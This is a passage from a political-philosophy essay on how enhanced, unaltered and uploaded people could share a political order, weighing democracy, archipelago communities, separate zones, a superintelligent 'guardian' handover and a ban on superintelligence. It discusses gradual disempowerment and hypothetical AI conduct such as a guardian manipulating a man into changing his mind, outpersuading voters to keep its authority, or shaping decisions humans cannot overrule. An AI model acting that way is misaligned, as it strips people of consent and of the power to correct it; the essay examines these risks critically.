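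Uploads have the least protection. A doctor who destroyed a living person's brain in a scanner would probably face a homicide charge, since in most countries consent is no defence to killing. But the upload might have no standing to bring a legal claim. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to artificial intelligence, and Utah followed in 2024. Neither legislature had uploads in mind, but a judge in either state might have to decide whether a program that remembered being human was a person or software.

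## What political order could hold altered and unaltered people together?

A judge deciding whether an upload was a person would probably compare it with ordinary humans. If nearly everyone became far more capable, a later judge might compare people with the new majority instead and ask whether Jonas was competent to run his own life.

### Could unaltered people lose their standing as adults?

The philosopher Daniel Wikler raised this worry in a 2009 essay, "Paternalism in the Age of Cognitive Enhancement". Most societies take some decisions away from adults with severe cognitive impairments to protect them from serious harm. A guardian may sign their contracts, manage their money and consent to their medical treatment. Yet nobody thinks a brilliant person may take over the affairs of an average one. The usual explanation is that competence has a threshold, and people who can manage the ordinary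 tasks of life gain no extra rights by being better at them.

But the difficulty of those tasks depends on who else is doing them. Loans and tenancy agreements are about as complicated as an average adult can handle, because average adults have to use them. If nine in ten people had implants, banks might sell mortgages whose terms changed every minute in response to hundreds of variables. Jonas could ruin himself with one as easily as a severely impaired person can with an ordinary mortgage. The majority could then, without any ill will, appoint a guardian for him by the same reasoning people accept today.

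Allen Buchanan argues in "Moral Status and Human Enhancement" (also 2009) that moral status has a threshold too. On the kind of account he defends, people have full status if they can respond to reasons and answer for what they do. Ines may reason faster than Jonas, but that does not make her more of a person, just as a professor is not more of a person than a bus driver. Buchanan cannot rule out a higher status, but he finds it hard to imagine what capacity would create one.

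This is a good reply to anyone who thinks Jonas would matter less. It does not remove Wikler's worry, because people under guardianship cannot sign a lease even though they too have full moral status.

*From Chance to Choice* (2000), which Buchanan and Wikler wrote with two colleagues, offers a better answer. They point out that a society chooses how demanding its shared way of working will be, and this choice determines who counts as disabled. A family that plays bridge leaves out the youngest child, while a simpler card game would include everyone but bore the adults. Both interests are legitimate. On this view, if Jonas cannot understand a mortgage, the fair response is to make banks offer one he can understand, rather than to give him a guardian. Other people's improvements would then not make competence harder for him to achieve.

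### What if the state no longer needs anyone?

Somebody would have to make the banks do this, and "Gradual Disempowerment", a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and five colleagues, gives a reason to doubt that governments would. States serve people partly because of elections and partly because they need people to pay taxes, fight wars and staff offices, so a population that stops cooperating can bring a government down. AI that replaced workers, soldiers and officials would remove this pressure. This could happen through each ministry choosing the cheaper and better system, without anyone seizing power. The paper predicts that people would lose influence over the economy and culture in the same way, and that each loss would make the others harder to reverse.

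Suppose 90 per cent of a government's revenue depends on people's work, and a third of the workers go on strike. The government loses 30 per cent of its revenue and has to negotiate. If only 3 per cent of its revenue depends on their work, the same strike costs it 1 per cent, and it can wait for the strikers to give up.

Governments that depend on oil revenue show a milder form of this, and many of them are not very accountable to their citizens. Norway is an encouraging exception. It was already a stable democracy when it found oil, which suggests that good institutions can survive oil wealth if they are established first. But Norway still needs its citizens to run its hospitals and pay income tax, so its example doesn't show what happens when a state no longer needs its people.

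If AI outperforms both Ines and Jonas, they would both lose their leverage. They therefore share an interest in strong institutions, though they may disagree about almost everything those institutions decide.

### A farm, a school and a vote

Suppose Jonas now lives on a small farm with his wife and two children, all unaltered. Ines, who has her memory implant, lives next door. Mira, an upload, owns a growing data centre nearby. They have three disputes.

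Mira wants to put more computers on the family's fields. She has offered ten times what farmland is worth, but the family will not sell, so she has asked the council to force them. Ines wants the only local school to teach at the speed of the 50 pupils with implants, which would leave the ten without implants unable to follow any lesson. Mira cannot gain votes by copying herself, because her copies share a single vote. But she and Ines also want voters to pass a test before they vote on technical questions, and no unaltered person could pass it.

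Five designs for a political order would settle these disputes in different ways.

| Design | The farm | The school | The test for voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| One democratic state | A court decides whether the public benefit justifies a forced sale | One public system has to teach both groups | Unlawful, since citizens vote as equals |
| Many communities | The community that holds the land decides | Each community runs its own | Each community decides for itself |
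| Separate territories | Mira cannot buy land in a zone for humans only | The family's zone teaches unaltered children | Ines and Mira vote in another zone |
| An AI guardian | The council decides, unless the guardian protects homes | The council decides, unless the guardian protects schooling | Depends on which rights the guardian protects |
| No superintelligence | As in the democratic state, but Mira may not exist for decades | Fewer pupils have implants | As in the democratic state |

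Each answer is only as good as whoever enforces it.

### One state with equal citizens

Hughes's 2004 book *Citizen Cyborg* proposes a single democratic state for everyone. Citizenship would depend on being a person, which for Hughes means being self-aware, rather than on having a human body. The state would help people pay for enhancement and regulate the dangerous kinds. This would suit Mira, whom Idaho might treat as software, and protect Jonas's vote.

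It protects his farm much less. In *Kelo v. New London* (2005), the US Supreme Court let a Connecticut city force homeowners to sell so that a private developer could bring in jobs and taxes. The developer never built the project. Mira's data centre would probably bring in far more tax than the farm, so the family could lose its land even in a state that treated everyone equally.

Courts, police and elected officials would enforce the family's rights. If this protection failed, the most likely cause would be a majority changing the law. If unaltered people are 15 per cent of voters, they cannot block a constitutional amendment that needs a two-thirds vote. The constitution could let them block some amendments by also requiring a majority of unaltered voters.

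In Northern Ireland's assembly, some decisions need support from both unionists and nationalists, so neither can simply outvote the other. The drawback is that the assembly was out of action for roughly ten of its first 25 years, often after one side walked out. A veto for unaltered people should therefore cover very little, perhaps only voting rights, legal competence and the right to refuse alteration. Altered people should have the same veto in case the majority turns against them. Even this limited veto would need an official list of who is altered, and some people would lie to be counted in the smaller group.

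The veto also works only while officials obey the constitution. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, officials will have less and less reason to obey it, and an equal vote could lose its power. Hughes's design has an advantage here because its courts and elections already exist, so citizens could strengthen them now, while governments still need citizens' work.

### Many communities and the right to leave

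Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that no single way of life could suit everybody. His utopia is a framework in which people form communities with their own rules and leave any they dislike. A community could forbid implants or require them, as long as members were free to leave.

Chandran Kukathas goes further in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003). He holds that communities need not respect liberal values internally, and that the essential freedom is the freedom to leave. In Scott Alexander's 2014 essay "Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism", each group settles its own island. A central government stops the islands from attacking or polluting one another and makes sure children know they can leave.

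This would end the argument about the school. Jonas's community could run a slow school and Ines's a fast one, and neither would have to persuade the other. People could also see how life in each community turned out before choosing one.

But the freedom to leave is worth little to someone who has nowhere to go. Hutterites are a Christian group who own everything in common. A colony in Manitoba expelled members who had joined another church. The expelled members asked for a share of the colony's property, but the Supreme Court of Canada refused in *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970). Kukathas does not think a high cost makes people unfree to leave. That may be a fair use of the word "free", but a higher cost still lets a community treat its members worse before they leave. If leaving would cost Jonas's family £150,000, the community can make their lives worse by almost that much before they would gain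 by going.

A full right to exit therefore includes the means to live elsewhere. The simplest way to provide them is a public income paid directly to each person, wherever they live, and never through the community. Children need more than money. The political theorist Susan Moller Okin argued that girls in traditional communities often lack the schooling and confidence to leave, so those who most need to go are the least able to. An outside official would have to check that Jonas's children learned enough to live next to Ines's, and his community might regard that as interference.

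Leaving could be hardest for the people who have changed most. Jonas, who is unaltered, takes his whole mind with him when he leaves. A merged person might do half their thinking on machines that the community owns. Mira, an upload, could send a copy of herself to another community, but the old one might keep a copy too and force it to work. For an upload, the right to leave has to include hardware elsewhere and proof that the old host has deleted everything.

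Nozick's own model, in which communities compete for members, also has a problem. No community would offer a newcomer more than that person adds, because its other members would otherwise be better off without the newcomer. This works well for people who have something to add. But if AI has made Jonas's work worthless, no other community has an economic reason to take his family in, so threatening to leave will not improve how his own community treats him.

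The central government enforces all this, so it has to be stronger than the strongest community. Small differences in growth could soon make that impossible. Alexander (2026), in *Introducing Plan A*, gives the arithmetic for two rival countries. If one grows by 150 per cent a year and the other by 100 per cent, then after ten years the first is

(2.5/2)¹⁰ ≈ 9

times larger relative to the second than it was at the start. A community of uploads could outgrow a community of farmers far faster than that. Once it also outgrew the central government, it could ignore the rules, and the other communities would keep their freedom only as long as it suited the uploads.

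### Separate territories

Max Tegmark's 2017 book *Life 3.0* imagines a future in which property rights hold together a world divided into three kinds of zone. Some zones are only for machines. In mixed zones, humans live with robots, uploads and people who are part machine. Human-only zones exclude any machine above a set level of intelligence.

Unlike the other designs, zones would give Jonas a place where nobody he competes with has an implant. They would also keep Mira away from his fields. But either he or Ines would have to move, and the same thing would happen again when one of his children wanted an implant, so borders would divide families.

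Each zone would rely on the others to keep their promises. Tegmark himself doubts that superintelligent machines would go on respecting human property, and humans have broken such promises to each other. In 1868 the United States signed a treaty that reserved the Black Hills for the Sioux. Miners travelling with an army expedition found gold there in 1874, settlers followed, and Congress took the land in 1877. The Supreme Court upheld an award of compensation in 1980, but the Sioux have refused the money because they want the land back. If promises to Jonas's zone were enforced only this late and only with money, they would not stop others from taking its land once they had a use for it.

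Some harms would cross the border between zones even if everyone kept their promises. Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts from the sun. If a machine zone started at today's world total and doubled its use every year, its waste heat would reach 1 per cent of the solar energy the Earth absorbs in about six years. That alone would warm the planet by roughly 0.7°C. So zones need a common authority that can limit what the most powerful zone does on its own land, and the archipelago could not guarantee one.

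### A guardian that nobody can overpower

An aligned superintelligence, meaning one whose aims match what people want from it, could fill that gap. It could protect the weakest community from the strongest without relying on anyone's taxes. People who support this arrangement would be choosing a handover, in which people give AI systems final authority over the direction of society.

Alexander defended the idea in an October 2026 essay, "Against Against Handover". Parekh (2026) recounts in *AI* that Alexander distinguishes it from successionism because handoverists put human interests first and think aligned AIs in charge might serve those interests best. The essay describes five versions: Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. In the last, people who are satisfied that a godlike AI is fully aligned ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit".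 Teslo (2026) quotes these words with alarm in *Handing over humanity*.

The first version's name recalls Turkey's generals, who saw themselves as guardians of Kemal Atatürk's secular republic. They let politicians govern but overthrew or forced out four governments between 1960 and 1997. Like them, a guardian with a narrow job still decides for itself when the job requires action.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* offers the most detailed plan for a limited handover. Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published it in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction, and the Project calls it the least bad plan it knows of. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They put nearly all AI chips in data centres that both countries can inspect. In the mid-2030s, they pause AI development at systems about as capable as the best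 human experts. Those AIs spend years working out how to make their successors trustworthy.

Around 2040, people hand the AIs what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of government, once they are very confident the AIs are aligned. The AIs would control the nuclear missiles, for example, and refuse to launch them for someone attempting a coup. Humans would keep the "policy layer", which covers ordinary decisions.

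By then, most people would live on a citizen's dividend linked to the supply of computing power. It starts at $25,000 per person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. According to Rodriguez and Cox, only 8 per cent of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37. Jonas's family would be rich but would have lost nearly all its leverage several years before the handover. The authors give something like Plan A a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15 per cent even if it does.

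A guardian that only prevented coups and nuclear war would leave Ines and Mira free to outvote the family, because the family's three disputes all belong to the policy layer. To protect the family's right to stay unaltered, the guardian would need the authority to enforce that right and therefore to interpret it. It would have to decide whether a test that no unaltered person can pass is a fair qualification or a way of taking away unaltered people's vote. The scenario's epilogue already bans slavery and torture, and participants in the discussion *ai 2040 plan a* suggest that it might also need exit rights or a rule against brainwashing. One of the scenario's authors replies there that, by that stage, people should mostly be handing such questions to the AIs. Each added protection would make the family safer from their neighbours but more dependent on the guardian.

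### Selling a galaxy

In the epilogue, everyone also receives claims on distant galaxies and can trade them for property on Earth. Wealthy people buy up the claims of others, which leaves a permanent underclass that is rich by today's standards.

This could harm unaltered people. The essay *contra ai 2040 on permanent inequality* points out that more resources would eventually mean more years of life, so someone who sold for too little might die about a thousand times sooner than the buyer. It compares this to Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave ordinary people vouchers for shares in state companies. Most sold them for very little, and a few buyers ended up in control. Jonas would be bargaining with people like Mira, who could predict his reactions better than he could.

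The essay proposes banning people from selling or borrowing against their share, as many countries ban people from selling a kidney. It also proposes leaving most of space unallocated so that later generations can decide. The ban would prevent some sales that benefit both sides, and Jonas may have no use for a galaxy. But a family that sells in 2041 cannot undo the sale when a grandchild uploads and needs the resources. The AI Futures Project suggests a waiting period, which would give less protection than a ban. Letting people rent out their share for a limited time would preserve most of the benefits of trade.

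In the comments, one reader expects some people to remain unaltered for a million years. The reader asks what everyone else is supposed to do if these people "won't opt in", then wonders whether staying unaltered might be best for them. A guardian would have to take a position on that question. If it believed everyone would be better off enhanced, it could respect Jonas's refusal and still spend centuries arranging his life so that he changed his mind.

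### The case against handing over

The main reason to consider a handover is that human control is dangerous. If humans had a 0.5 per cent chance each year of destroying everything through war or a coup, the risk over a century would be 39 per cent. A guardian with a 10 per cent chance of a fatal hidden flaw, but otherwise perfectly safe, would be much less risky.

The same figures can favour waiting. If ten more years of research cut the chance of a flaw to 2 per cent, then waiting ten years before handing over carries a total risk of

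1 − 0.995¹⁰ × 0.98 ≈ 6.8 per cent,

which is less than 10 per cent. A handover also happens only once, while people who wait can still change their minds. Someone who accepts the argument for a guardian should therefore want to know how fast the research is progressing before agreeing to a date.

Teslo asks how anyone could establish that an AI was benevolent. She also objects that a guardian leaves no obvious place for democracy or for the consent of most of humanity. The AI Futures Project could reply that in its scenario governments agree to the handover. That only partly answers her, because China's government is not elected. Even in a democracy, people who had grown used to trusting AI advisers would be voting on whether to trust AI, and those who voted against would have to live under the guardian permanently.

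Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, argues that nothing could be fully aligned with humanity, because every person and group is a coalition of conflicting wills and there is no single human will for an AI to serve. Zhou also thinks that any permanent settlement creates permanent losers, who are right to reject it, and Zhou's own answer is "I do not consent."

The point about conflict is persuasive, since no adviser, however wise, can find an outcome for the farm that both Mira and the family want. But every government creates losers, and Zhou's argument would go too far if it ruled out all governments. People can usually tolerate losing a vote that they might win next time. The argument depends mostly on the word "permanent", so it counts heavily against the God version and much less against a guardian that people could dismiss.

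### Does anyone in charge want this?

The debate reached the heads of the AI companies in November 2026. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that many people at Anthropic think humanity should hand some authority to superintelligent systems. The article relied partly on unnamed sources. It also cited an old company slide that imagined a "utopia ruled by god in a box", and remarks by the chief executive, Dario Amodei, in favour of handing life-critical decisions to AI. Amodei had also said that people would want to stay in charge of many decisions even if their decisions were worse.

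Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei wants AI to remain subject to democratic processes and distinguished between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task such as designing a drug. Sam Altman had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" earlier that month. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of using phrases about human control as marketing while building much the same products.

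People disagree about how far to believe Amodei's denial. Axios stands by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) notes that he did not address his earlier remarks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with everything Amodei has said in public. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and says other leaders at Anthropic have been more explicit. Teslo estimates, based on personal impressions from a few weeks in San Francisco rather than a survey, that 30 to 40 per cent of AI safety researchers outside the companies hold some version of the view.

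Outsiders cannot know what Amodei privately believes, but his beliefs matter less than they seem to. His distinction between governing and completing tasks is sound for a single task, but many tasks together can amount to governing. Suppose the council asks one AI to value the family's land, another to assign pupils to classes and a third to write the test for voters. Nobody has handed over authority, yet AI systems have shaped the outcome of all three disputes. If the councillors cannot follow the AIs' reasoning, they will find it hard to overrule. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose control in this way, and a chief executive's sincere opposition to a handover would not prevent it.

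Mowshowitz thinks most AI companies know that people do not want a handover but have no better plan. The alternatives he has seen, other than not building superintelligence, are either worse or too unstable to last.

### Not building it

The physicist Anthony Aguirre argued for this in a 2025 essay, "Keep the Future Human". He thinks the danger comes from combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy in one system. A program that excels at protein folding but can do nothing else is a tool, and so is a general assistant that acts only when someone asks. He wants governments to cap the computing power used for AI, hold developers strictly liable for the most dangerous systems, and put the effort into powerful tools instead.

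This is the only one of the five designs that tries to preserve people's bargaining power. If AI assists workers but cannot replace most of them, the state would still need Jonas's taxes and his neighbours' labour, so strikes would still matter. Mira probably would not exist for several decades, and by then the town would have had time to get used to implants.

A ban on superintelligence would burden patients and people who want to change. Ines could still have an implant if researchers could develop one with weaker AI, but uploading might come too late for her. The ban would also have to cover uploads that improved themselves, or someone could build a superintelligence by starting from a person. So a policy that sounds neutral between Ines and Jonas would in practice favour Jonas. It can still be right, because Ines would lose less from a delay than everyone would lose from a failed superintelligence,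 but its supporters should not claim that it leaves everybody's options open.

Governments would enforce the ban by controlling chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to become decisive. But chips and software would keep improving, so the ban would get harder to enforce every year unless governments also restricted research. Alexander points out that nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted a few decades before they lapsed. He thinks a slowdown should therefore have a goal it can reach within a decade or two.

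If enforcement failed, whoever was most willing to cheat could build a superintelligence in secret, and the world might have no agreed plan for dealing with it. Governments with very effective enforcement might keep their inspection powers for other purposes. By late 2026 a ban would also have to deal with existing systems, since Mills reports that some employees of top AI companies consider their unreleased models too powerful ever to release.

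### What is the choice worth if nobody can change the rules?

Suppose the guardian works. It is kind, it never makes Jonas change, it lets Ines become whatever she likes, and the family keeps the farm. But no vote, strike or court case could alter its rules.

The philosopher Philip Pettit describes a slave whose kindly master never interferes. If freedom means that nobody interferes, this slave is free. Pettit thinks this definition is wrong, because the slave still depends on the master's goodwill. On his view, Jonas and Ines would be well treated but not free.

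A defender of the guardian will point out that Jonas gives up little. In a country of 50 million voters, his ballot almost never decides anything, while his body and mind affect every hour of his life. Most people forced to choose between the vote and control over their own brain would keep control over their brain, and they would be right. A free choice of body and mind is therefore worth having even under rules that nobody can change, and many people in history would gladly have accepted it on those terms.

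A guarantee that nobody can change would protect people much less than it appears to, however, because people writing rules in 2040 would have to define refusal, consent and personhood for kinds of mind that did not yet exist. Some of their definitions would be wrong. A rule that protected "unaltered people" might leave out someone whose only change was a treatment for dementia, or it might let a company own the part of a merged person's thinking that ran on its machines. The victims of such a mistake could campaign to correct it if the rules could be changed. Otherwise, people's freedom would depend on the original rules being right, or on the guardian agreeing with their complaint.

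The power to change the rules also threatens people's choice over self-modification, since a majority could use it to make implants compulsory. So it makes sense to protect a few things very strongly, such as the right to refuse and the right to leave, and to keep everything else open to change. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends making new global institutions explicitly temporary and delaying decisions about space. An expiry date is a useful protection because those who benefit from an arrangement have to win support to renew it, rather than their opponents having to win support to end it, as they would under permanent rules.

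A guardian's authority could also lapse every ten years unless a majority of altered voters and a majority of unaltered voters both renewed it. This would meet much of Zhou's objection, but it would make the guardian less able to prevent war, which is what its supporters most want from it, because people could dismiss it and then start one. The guardian might also be persuasive enough to win every vote. Campaigns without AI advisers would help with this second problem, but nothing would remove the first as long as people can take back control.

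They could also lose the power to change the rules even if the constitution stayed the same. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one participant worries that believers will tell their AI assistants to keep them faithful to a religion, and that others will copy them to prove their loyalty. People could do the same with a political party, or with the guardian itself. If most voters had arranged never to reconsider, elections would continue but always produce the same result. Jonas's children could have every right their father had and still be unable to persuade that majority.
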